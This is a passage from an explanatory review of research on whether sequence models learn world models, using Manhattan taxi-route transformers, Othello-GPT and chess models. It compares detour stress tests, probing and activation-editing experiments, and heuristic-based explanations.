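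On a grid with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It would score almost perfectly on single moves while containing no information about the game.

Catching it requires looking further ahead. Suppose the grid has six rows, and the first column holds two discs on one board and four on another. Every column is open on both boards, so the legal next moves are identical. But a player can drop three more discs into the first column on the first board and only two on the second, so the sequence "1, 1, 1" distinguishes them. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, shows more generally that two states differ exactly when some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. That sequence may be long. In an example with two larger boards, about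 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both and so do not tell them apart.

Two measures follow from this idea. Sequence distinction tests whether a model can tell two different states apart, using the shortest sequences that are valid from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model accepts after the first state and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing sequences that correctly separate the two states. Sequence compression tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The random Connect-4 program passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a separate state would have the opposite problem, so both measures are needed.

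For the taxi models, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. In the compression test, the researchers pick two routes of equal length that end in the same state. They have the model generate 30 continuations after one route, then check the probability it gives each move in them after the other route. The pair fails if any move has a probability below 1%.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
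|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but half the time it fails to treat two routes to the same state alike. This failure rate is weaker evidence against a learned map than it may seem, because the test is very strict. If each continuation has about 60 moves, 30 continuations contain about 1,800 moves. A model that put just one move in 2,600 below the threshold, independently of the others, would fail on half of its pairs.

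The results also depend on the threshold. At one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, the random-walk model scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall. These scores suggest a much better map than the headline figures do, though still an imperfect one. At one in a million, compression rises to 0.99 but recall drops to 0.11, because the model then accepts almost anything. The shortest-path models do poorly on distinction at every threshold, so the case against them is stronger.

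Beckmann and colleagues found that the compression score also depends on how far away the destination is. They kept the same 60 pairs of routes and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. The score therefore partly measures how long a model can keep going without a mistake. It can also be too high, because a model may continue two routes in the same wrong way. Early in training, one of their models scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its trips stayed on real streets.

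Vafa and colleagues also applied both measures to ordinary language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. A state here is the set of seating plans that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined where everyone sat, but it scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. It often accepted a new clue after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that allowed the same seating plans.

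### Drawing a map from the routes

To show what the taxi models' mistakes look like, the researchers tried to draw a map on which each model's routes would be correct. They asked each model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program started with the real intersections in place but no streets, and followed the routes one at a time. If a direction matched a real street, the program drew that street. Otherwise, it invented a street to a nearby intersection, choosing the intersection that let the rest of the route continue for longest. An intersection could have only one exit in each direction. In the main maps, it could have at most four exits, and invented streets could be at most half a mile long.

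A model with a correct map and no other faults would produce the real map of Manhattan. The random-walk model's map has many false streets, including some labelled north-west that run east and some that would have to pass over other streets. Even with these false streets, the program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes into the map. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa describes the inconsistency as getting one map of Manhattan after a right turn and a completely different one after a left.

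A few random errors might be enough to ruin a map drawn from a model's routes. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed a direction at random in 20% of them, to match the share of the random-walk model's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was, so the model's mistakes are not just random errors. They don't necessarily come from a false map, though, because losing track of one's position on a correct map would also cause mistakes that aren't random.

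The choice of trips also made the task harder. According to Beckmann and colleagues, randomly paired origins and destinations are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for the endpoints of a random walk from the training distribution. On the random pairs, the share of valid routes fell from more than 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore drew more maps, using 50,000 routes between pairs like those in training. More than 95% of these routes were valid, but the maps still contained false streets.

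### Changing what the model has to predict

Models are usually trained to predict only the next item in a record. Some researchers think this causes the problem, because a model can often guess a legal turn without keeping a full summary of where it is and where it is going.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second training task called next-latent prediction. A small extra network takes the model's current internal state and the next direction, and predicts the internal state after that move. This pushes the model to store everything relevant to the rest of the trip in its current state instead of looking back through the record each time. The extra network isn't needed when the model produces routes.

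A later study trained models on random walks, then tested them with a 75% chance of a random detour at each move. It found that 85% of trips were valid with ordinary training and 95% with next-latent prediction. Even the 85% is well above the 74% that Vafa and colleagues measured, but the protocol had changed in several ways. The new models had 48 layers, like the original random-walk model, but were much narrower, with 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They trained for six passes over the data instead of one. The shortest routes for the test trips were at most 50 moves long, down from 100.

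Beckmann and colleagues ran the released models through the same adversarial test, with a 75% chance of a detour at each move. The original large model succeeded on 63.1% of trips, the newer small model with ordinary training on 77.5%, and the one with next-latent prediction on 78.5%. Next-latent prediction therefore added one percentage point on this test, while the different architecture and longer training together added about fourteen. The benefit of next-latent prediction may be larger for random detours, but nobody yet knows whether it holds for detours in general.

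Multi-token prediction, which also makes the model predict several moves further ahead, did equally well in the tests by Teoh and colleagues, with 95% of trips valid after random detours. Its compression score was 0.64, slightly below the 0.65 of ordinary training. A related method that predicts upcoming moves jointly scored only 0.32 for compression but still completed 87% of its trips. Among these newer models, the detour results agree only weakly with the measures of Vafa and colleagues, who had pointed to such agreement as a sign that their measures work.

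*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a drawback of predicting further ahead. It makes a model's internal states more similar for trips that will later pass through the same place, even when their next legal moves differ. On an artificial street network, a model that predicted four moves ahead gave illegal shortcuts about six times the probability that an ordinary model did, though the probability remained tiny. Penalising the model when its prediction of a future internal state differed from the state it had after following the real route removed a good part of the increase.

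They then trained models on the Manhattan shortest paths and, with 1% probability at each move, replaced the model's choice with a different legal turn picked at random. Over 1,000 trips, ordinary training gave 69.2% valid trips, predicting eight moves ahead gave 71.6%, and adding the penalty gave 73.3%. About 68% of trips probably met no detour, so the gain among the rest is larger than the overall gain. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the share of trips that stayed valid after at least one detour rose from about 4% to about 16%. Compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

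| Test | Training routes | Detours per move | Ordinary training | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | random walks | random, 75% | 85% | 95% (next-latent) |
| Beckmann and colleagues | random walks | adversarial, 75% | 77.5% | 78.5% (next-latent) |
| Zhong and colleagues | shortest paths | random, 1% | 69.2% | 73.3% (eight moves ahead, with penalty) |

So far, changing the training routes has helped models handle detours far more than changing the training objective. The best of the new shortest-path models still fails on about a quarter of its trips when the experimenters replace one move in a hundred. The original model, given ordinary training on random walks, completed every trip even when they replaced one move in ten.

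## Does failing the taxi detour test show that the model has no map?

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of their taxi models, not even the random-walk model, had recovered the street map of Manhattan, and they blamed this for the failures under detours. But a driver with a correct map can also fail to find a new route if they don't know where the car is or which way to head. Beckmann and colleagues tested this possibility on the random-walk model and found that its map was largely correct, but that it sometimes lost track of its position on the map.

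### Reading the taxi's position

The random-walk model processes each item of a route in 48 layers. After each layer, its activations for that item form a list of 1,600 numbers. Beckmann and colleagues recorded these lists on many rides and averaged them for each intersection. They then subtracted the average over all intersections from each intersection's average to get a code for that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

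At layer 18, this method identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time. Errors at rarely visited intersections barely affect that overall figure, so the researchers also scored each intersection separately. The method was at least 90% accurate at 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections on the test rides, and 77.8% accurate at the worst one.

A "teleportation" test uses a causal intervention to check whether the model relies on this information. When the taxi is one move from its destination, the researchers subtract the code for its intersection from the activations. They then add the code for another intersection, where the destination is one move away in a different direction.

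On 200 scenes of this kind in Manhattan, the edited model chose the move that suited its false position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the codes of random intersections. Over a larger set of 24,877 scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections tested. It worked at least once for 99.3% of them, which is a much easier standard to meet.

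### Streets and a compass

A map must record how its intersections connect, so Beckmann and colleagues first checked whether the code for each intersection contains its exits. They fed each intersection's average from layer 31 into the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. For 99.4% of intersections, the directions that received more than 1% probability were exactly the real exits.

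To test whether the model also represents where the exits lead, the researchers gave it a prompt made of averaged activations, which belonged to no particular ride. They added the code for one intersection, entered a direction, and measured which intersection's code grew most. For 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, the code for the intersection at the other end grew most, and for 93.3% it was among the top five. They also trained eight probes, one for each compass direction, to predict from an ordinary ride where a move in that direction would lead. At intersections not used in training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time.

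The evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections. The codes also contain latitude and longitude, so a probe might get some answers from geography alone, by guessing an intersection a little further north. The test with the added code avoids this problem because the model itself has to produce the next position, but its results are erratic. For the two smaller random-walk models that Teoh and colleagues trained, the right intersection was in the top five for only 39.7% and 17.5% of streets, although both models handle detours better than the large one. Beckmann and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that a model has the streets but don't treat a low score as evidence that it lacks them, so the test can hardly count against a map.

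The researchers also found a two-dimensional plane in the model's activations, which they call the goal compass, where the angle matches the direction from the current intersection to the destination. They could read the direction from it with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi drove in that direction, also with a median error of 18 degrees, measured over up to 12 moves.

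They then removed the plane. On trips of 18 to 32 moves, the share of taxis that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%, though 99.5% of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane of the same size left arrivals at 94%. Even on trips of three to six moves, removing the compass lowered arrivals from 100% to 68%.

The 23% alone doesn't show that the model had no map. The taxi was still following real streets, and a detour score depends on three separate abilities: having a map, locating oneself on it and using it to steer.

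### How the taxi loses its place

The model keeps a running estimate of its position, which it updates mainly from its last few positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, when the researchers erased the position information from all earlier steps, they could read the current intersection with only 14.8% accuracy, down from 99.8%. When they kept the six most recent positions, accuracy was 91.7%. A mistake about one position can therefore affect the next.

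Mistakes arise because the codes overlap. Codes at right angles to each other would not interfere, but a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. The model has codes for more than 4,500 intersections, and 244 dimensions contain 90% of their variation. The angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. Researchers call this overlapping storage superposition. The signal for the true intersection stands out from the rest while it is strong, but when it weakens, background activity can make a wrong intersection's code the strongest.

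Many of these slips are harmless. Intersections with the same exits tend to have similar codes, so the model usually mistakes the taxi's intersection for one where the same moves are legal. The record of recent positions can then correct the estimate. If the signal weakens further, the model can mistake the taxi's intersection for a less similar one and may choose an exit that exists there but not where the taxi is.

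Beckmann and colleagues produced this error deliberately. They took 400 states from late in otherwise normal rides and pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection. The strongest push made 48% of the next moves illegal, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. This kind of error may also explain why the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the model's routes looked so much worse than one drawn from routes with random errors, because moves that belong to other intersections would produce patterns of false streets.

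Distance from the destination weakens the position signal. The researchers took 800 partial rides and changed only the destination, from a nearby intersection to a distant one. The signal weakened in 86.5% of them. The signal drops most sharply when the taxi is late in its ride and still far from its destination.

Training rides almost never contain such states, because their destinations are the places where random walks stopped. After 60 moves, at most about 40 remain, and a random walk of 40 moves on a plain grid typically ends about six blocks from where it began. The rest of the walk would have to be unusually straight to end 20 or more moves away. In rides like the training rides, only 0.1% of states are at least 60 moves in and at least 20 from the destination.

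The adversarial detour test repeatedly puts the taxi in this situation, because each detour forces the legal move that the model rates least likely, which nearly always leads away from the destination. With a 75% chance of a detour, the taxi makes about three forced moves for every one the model chooses. States at least 40 moves into the ride and at least 20 from the goal make up 32.3% of the test, compared with 0.4% of ordinary rides. The harm seems to come from the accumulation of forced moves, because the position signal changes about as much after a forced move as after one the model chose. The test therefore creates its own distribution shift, which is a rival explanation for the failures.

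### Giving the taxi its position back

If the model has a good map but loses track of its position, supplying the correct position should help. Beckmann and colleagues worked out the taxi's true intersection after every move and added the code for it at layer 11. The edit contained no information about the streets ahead or the way to the goal, so any improvement had to come from what the model already contained.

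In the adversarial test with a 75% chance of a detour, the edit raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%. With 1,000 trips, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points. On detour-free trips between random pairs of intersections, the share with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Comparisons between models also suggest that losing track of location matters on detours. The small random-walk model with ordinary training has map scores broadly similar to the large model's, but it completes 77.5% of the detour trips. On trips between random pairs, the code for a wrong intersection was strongest at 0.56% of its steps, compared with 1.52% for the large model.

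Still, the repair removed only about a quarter of the detour failures. Without it, illegal moves ended about 26% of trips. Even if the whole gain came from preventing these illegal moves, about two thirds of them would remain.

The repair may have been too weak because it strengthened the right code but left the background activity in place. In other experiments, the researchers edited the activations just before an illegal move. Clearing the background activity or restoring the signal made illegal moves less likely in every category of failure. Each edit covered only a single moment, so these experiments don't show how many whole trips would have succeeded. Some failures may also come from missing or wrong streets, which a correct position can't repair.

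The rules of the test could account for other failures. The experimenters keep forcing the taxi off course until it has barely enough moves left to arrive. It must then take almost the shortest route, but the model learned to wander in training. On ordinary trips between points 10 to 25 moves apart, its successful routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest length. The researchers drew each move on those trips at random from the model's predictions, so it may wander less in the detour test, which uses its top choice. Even so, a model with a perfect map and the same habit could run out of moves.

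The model might then stop wherever it is, since no training ride went on much longer. Beckmann and colleagues found a "give-up" signal that promotes stopping when the model is late in a ride and still far from the goal. A separate signal marks arrival. On long trips without detours, the arrival signal was active at the end of 93% of trips that stopped at the destination, but only 13% of trips that stopped elsewhere or ran to the move limit. So in many wrong stops, the model probably did not mistake another intersection for the goal.

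### The models trained on shortest paths

The argument that the model has a good map does not apply to the other two models, which usually failed at the first detour. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on all three.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works more than half the time | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
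| Moves for which probes predict the right next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error when researchers steer by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Trips completed with a 75% chance of adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path models can track the direction of their destination, but these tests show little evidence of a map. They resemble the greedy walker in the small town, which heads towards its goal with no information about how the streets connect.

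The low scores for reading intersections seem to conflict with the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in the same two models. Zhong and colleagues got similar probe accuracies, between 92.6% and 96.7%, from their own shortest-path models, which also performed poorly on detours.

Both sets of figures can be right. Vafa and colleagues counted the share of positions that their probe identified, while Beckmann and colleagues counted the share of intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy. If a method identified each intersection correctly 89% of the time, it would score 89% on the first measure and zero on the second.

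The methods of reading the model's activations also differ. A trained probe can use any combination of activations that helps to tell intersections apart, whereas the method based on averages replaces the probe with a simple comparison. When both were tested on the shortest-path model, a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time and the method based on averages 53.9%. Vafa and colleagues read the last layer, while Beckmann and colleagues used whichever layer worked best for their method.

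The shortest-path model's activations do contain the taxi's position, but it is less clear that the model uses that information much. When the researchers edited the activations to teleport the taxi, using the directions that the probe had learned, the model made the target move in 20.5% of scenes. Codes based on averages were worse than the probe at reading the position, but editing with them produced the target move in 35.5% of scenes. Without any edit, the model made that move in 2.5%.

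These models' failures go together with poor maps, but the maps may not be the cause. Beckmann and colleagues tried the repair only on the large random-walk model, so nobody knows how much a stronger position signal would help the others. Distribution shift is also a serious rival explanation, because even one forced move can put a shortest-path model on a kind of route absent from its training. The low street scores may partly reflect how hard it is to read the position at all. Similar probes that the researchers trained to name the current intersection were right only 50.3% and 33.2% of the time at intersections left out of the probes' training.

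In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a much smaller world. They trained language models on 4 × 4 grids and renamed the junctions in every example, so the models had to learn each layout from a walk in the prompt. One model learned to continue random walks, and others learned to read a walk and then give the shortest path between two junctions.

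The researchers erased the activations for earlier directions at different layers and checked whether the models could still do their tasks. The random-walk model, which had to complete loops of four to twelve moves, almost always failed when the erasure came in the early layers but scored 100% when it came at layer 8 or later. By then it had apparently combined the directions into a position and no longer needed them. The shortest-path models relied on the directions through all 12 layers. More training on prompts with random walks improved one model's results on larger grids, but it still relied on the directions. Because the models learned different tasks as well as different routes, the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

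### Two meanings of "incoherent map"

Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map in terms of behaviour. A model has done so only if the sequences of moves it can produce, ignoring those with negligible probability, are exactly the legal ones. A model that sends taxis down streets that don't exist fails this standard, whatever researchers find in its activations. Passengers also have little reason to care what else the model contains, because they depend on its routes.

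In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model by a network's contents, and contrast this with the approach of Vafa and colleagues. They point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. By their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function can read the state of the world from the network's activations. They call the model causal if it also helps determine the network's output.

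The random-walk model's intersection codes meet both conditions. But this definition covers only the current state, not where actions lead, so a network could satisfy it without representing any streets. The stronger claim that the model contains a map needs support from the street tests. Li and colleagues also allow for local world models, which guide behaviour in only some situations. The model's map may be one of these, since the model uses it well on ordinary rides but badly when it is late in a ride and far from its goal.

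The difference between the two meanings matters when Vafa and colleagues use incoherence to explain the model's failures under detours. If "incoherent" means only that the model's routes contradict each other or the real streets, the word describes the failures without explaining them. An explanation has to refer to something inside the model. For the random-walk model, the internal evidence points mainly to trouble keeping track of its position.

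Vafa and colleagues interpret a failure on the compression test as a sign that the model does not recognise that two routes have led to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The errors came later, as the model continued the ride.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give a general argument for this kind of analysis. They distinguish competence, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, from performance, what a system actually does. A system can fail even when it has the relevant competence. For example, they describe networks that had learned a general method for a type of addition but still gave wrong answers because memorised answers interfered with it.

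How this distinction applies to the taxi depends on what competence includes. If competence means knowing the streets, interference between intersection codes resembles their example. If it means navigating, it includes keeping track of one's position, and an experimenter who supplies the position after every move has done part of the task for the model. The repair is good evidence that the model has a usable map, but without that help the model is still not a good navigator.

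The two explanations also predict different results from further training. If the model has the wrong streets, it needs more routes that cover those streets. If its position signal fails late in a ride and far from the goal, training on such rides should help even in parts of Manhattan that the new rides don't cover. Beckmann and colleagues suggest this training but did not try it. If the model improved only on the streets in the new rides, that would count against their account.

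## What do altered board positions show about game-playing models?

Researchers tested the taxi model both by forcing moves on it and by editing the position in its activations. They have used both methods on models that play board games, and "counterfactual board" can refer to the result of either. It can mean a position the model would not normally encounter, which experimenters reach through odd moves or set up directly. It can also mean a board that exists only in the activations, where experimenters have changed the encoding of one disc or piece without changing the model's input. A model might handle a strange position without encoding a board at all, but an edit can work only if the model uses some encoding of the board.

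Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess for this purpose in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination. If an experimenter enters only a starting square, the model's completion shows where it treats that piece as able to go. This works for any piece, including one that nobody moved in the real game.

### Editing a disc inside Othello-GPT

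Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc on the board. The next legal moves depend on those colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model learned to predict the next square. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also trained a version on data with no games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time, so it can't have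 been repeating memorized games. Its training data may still have included some of the same positions, because different openings can lead to the same board.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, the simplest kind, misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, but about 26% on an untrained model.

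To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took an unfinished game and chose a disc to flip, such as a white one on E6. At a middle layer, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. The next layer partly undid the change because it also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit after each later layer. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the model's top ten squares and counted the illegal squares in that list plus the legal squares missing from it.

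They did this for 1,000 boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. The edit reduced the model's average number of prediction errors, scored against the altered boards, from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the stricter test because the training data could not have included examples of legal moves from them.

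Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same representation means black on one turn and white on the next. When they trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6%. They could then flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a vector to the activations at each layer, or erase it by adding another.

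| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

A complex probe might compute the board state from scattered clues in the activations, but a linear probe has little capacity to do so. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they had learned very similar board features, so the board code isn't specific to one model.

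### One board or many local rules?

These edits show that the model uses an internal representation of the board, but not how it computes that representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report from a research training programme, argues that the model uses many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

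The model seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as a row of the opponent's discs with one's own at the far end. According to the report, single neurons in three of the later layers detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, and each of these neurons relates to just one move. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because corners are rarely playable early on. Singh, Wen and colleagues later automated the search for neurons that follow such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

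We can compare four imaginary programs. The first stores whole games. The second has rules that derive the legal replies from the list of moves without constructing a board. The third uses local rules to fill in a board and other local rules to find the legal moves on it. The fourth updates the whole board with one compact procedure.

| Program | An opening is missing from training | Experimenters flip a disc in the activations | Experimenters force legal moves |
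|---|---|---|---|
| Stored games | fails | has no board to edit | fails |
| Rules without a board | passes if its rules are good enough | has no board to edit | passes if its rules are good enough |
| Local rules that fill in a board | passes | follows the edited board | passes |
| One compact procedure | passes | follows the edited board | passes |

The edits are evidence against the first two programs as full explanations of Othello-GPT, but they can't distinguish between the last two. If a neuron detects a row of the opponent's discs, flipping one of those discs in the activations should switch the neuron off, so local rules predict the same result.

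Some commenters on the report questioned whether the last two programs are so different. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves, once compiled, also runs as a long series of local checks, which would look like a heap of unrelated rules if they ran in parallel. Another noted that a transformer can't start from the finished board for the previous move, because that board is only ready at a layer the new calculation has already passed. So it has to work out each board from the list of up to 60 moves in eight layers.

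The distinction still matters for testing, because several local rules can fail at once on rare arrangements of discs. The report suggests that this might explain the model's few illegal moves. If so, these moves should cluster in positions where several rules fail.

Part of the model may resemble the program without a board. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the full board and the full set of legal moves first became readable. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so cruder rules may be enough to predict them. But editing the board changed the predictions in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model may use both the board and cruder rules at once.

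### Forced moves in Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran their detour test on Othello-GPT and on a second model that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. The table gives the percentage of games with no illegal moves at each probability of replacing a move.

| Training games | Replacement | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
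| Championship | adversarial | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Random | adversarial | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The championship model's collapse resembles that of the shortest-path taxi models, but much of it follows from the model's ordinary error rate. Li and colleagues had found that its top choice was illegal on 5.17% of moves in championship games it had not seen. At that rate, few 60-move games would be free of illegal moves:

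(1 − 0.0517)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04

The model avoids this problem in undisturbed games because it chooses every move for both sides and so stays on familiar lines. If the first replacement puts it into an unfamiliar game, where each later move has the usual 5.17% risk, then a 1% chance of replacement should leave about 67% of games valid. This is close to the measured 66% and 70%. With a 50% chance, the same reasoning predicts about 21%, because half of the model's choices are never played, but the measured share was at most 1%. Frequent replacements must therefore create positions that are harder for the model than those in new championship games.

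As with the taxi models, training on random moves had already made random detours familiar. The model trained on random games also had 20 million games, while the championship model had about 112,000, so the comparison can't show whether the variety or the number of games made the difference. The two models also differ in how well they encode the board. The best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong in the championship model and 1.7% in the model trained on random games.

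### Chess from unusual positions

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a model could learn to represent the board from human games if it had enough of them. He trained two models on the written records of 16 million online chess games, one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

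He then deleted a piece the model was about to move from the activations, leaving the written record unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, mostly because it still moved that piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. Much of this gain could come from suppressing the deleted piece's own moves. But the edit also changed which moves the model treated as possible for other pieces, because it now moved them to the square where the deleted piece still stood on the real board. The share of its moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%.

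Karvonen also started games with 20 random moves. The larger model's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The model estimates how good the players are and imitates them, and Karvonen attributed much of the drop to this rather than to memorisation of normal openings. A probe for skill classified 99.4% of games with random openings as played by weak players. When Karvonen took the average difference between activations in games by strong and weak players and added it to the model's activations, the win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%. The model therefore still had much of the ability it seemed to have lost, which the drop in wins alone would not have shown.

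Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a stricter test, in which an opponent who makes only legal moves tries to lead a chess model into an illegal one. They trained 24 models on six sets of games with four training methods. The opponent plays White, and its most effective strategy is to choose the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. This strategy led most of the models into an illegal move almost every time. Every model could be led into one, including those with the most training data, whose ordinary moves were legal at least 99.75% of the time.

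A model trained on 16 million human games at first seemed to be an exception. The table gives the percentage of games in which it made an illegal move after openings from its training data and after random openings.

| White's strategy | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 11 | 24 | 36 | 50 |
| The moves the model rates least likely | 7 | 17 | 27 | 37 |
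| Looking ahead for illegal replies | 38–39 | 67 | 79 | 86 |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had seemed reliable because its moves lead games back towards familiar positions. The second strategy, the adversarial detour of Vafa and colleagues, was weaker here than random moves, so a model that passes this test may still make many errors that a better-chosen sequence would expose.

These results also cast some doubt on the idea that random training games produce better world models. A model trained in the same way on 10 million random chess games made an illegal move in 67% of games against a random opponent. The model trained on human games did better than this even after 60 random moves. This may be partly because a model that plays well soon checkmates a random opponent, so it has fewer chances to make an illegal move. The two models also differed in their amount of training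 data and their openings.

Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the board their probes read and the moves their models chose. In the model trained on 16 million human games, only 19% of the illegal moves made under an attack on the probe would have been legal on the probe's board. The rest were also illegal on that board, but the model chose them anyway. This seems to contradict Karvonen, who changed his models' moves by editing their internal representation of the board.

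The results may differ because the studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, when the model has almost finished choosing its move. Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his eight-layer model. Editing the best layer gave 85.5% legal moves on the altered board, but editing the last gave only 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without an edit. An encoding of the board can influence the move in the middle of the calculation but no longer do so by the end. The models and training also differed, so settling the question would require editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models.

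All these models have to work out the board from a list of moves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) instead gave their model the current board as input. They trained it to copy Stockfish's moves in standard chess, then tested it on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. It chose a legal move in 96.5% of them. In artificial positions with up to 15 knights, it chose a legal move 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

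Legal moves in unusual positions are weak evidence that a game-playing model has an internal model of the whole game. A knight moves in the same way wherever it starts, so a set of local rules for each piece would pass most of this test. In one set of 1,000 unusual puzzles, the model made only four illegal moves, each with a piece that had to stay put to shield its king. These errors fit the local-rules explanation, because avoiding them requires a player to consider what lies on either side of the piece.

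Playing well on an unfamiliar board takes more than making legal moves. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. Against people and programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were about the same (1550 and 1571). The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar openings and so play less well in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If so, a detour test that scores a model against other players partly measures how well those players cope with the change.

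### Finding look-ahead with altered puzzles

A model may represent the board accurately and still choose moves without looking ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural-network chess engine. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves, but they studied the network alone, which rates every legal move on a given board in one pass.

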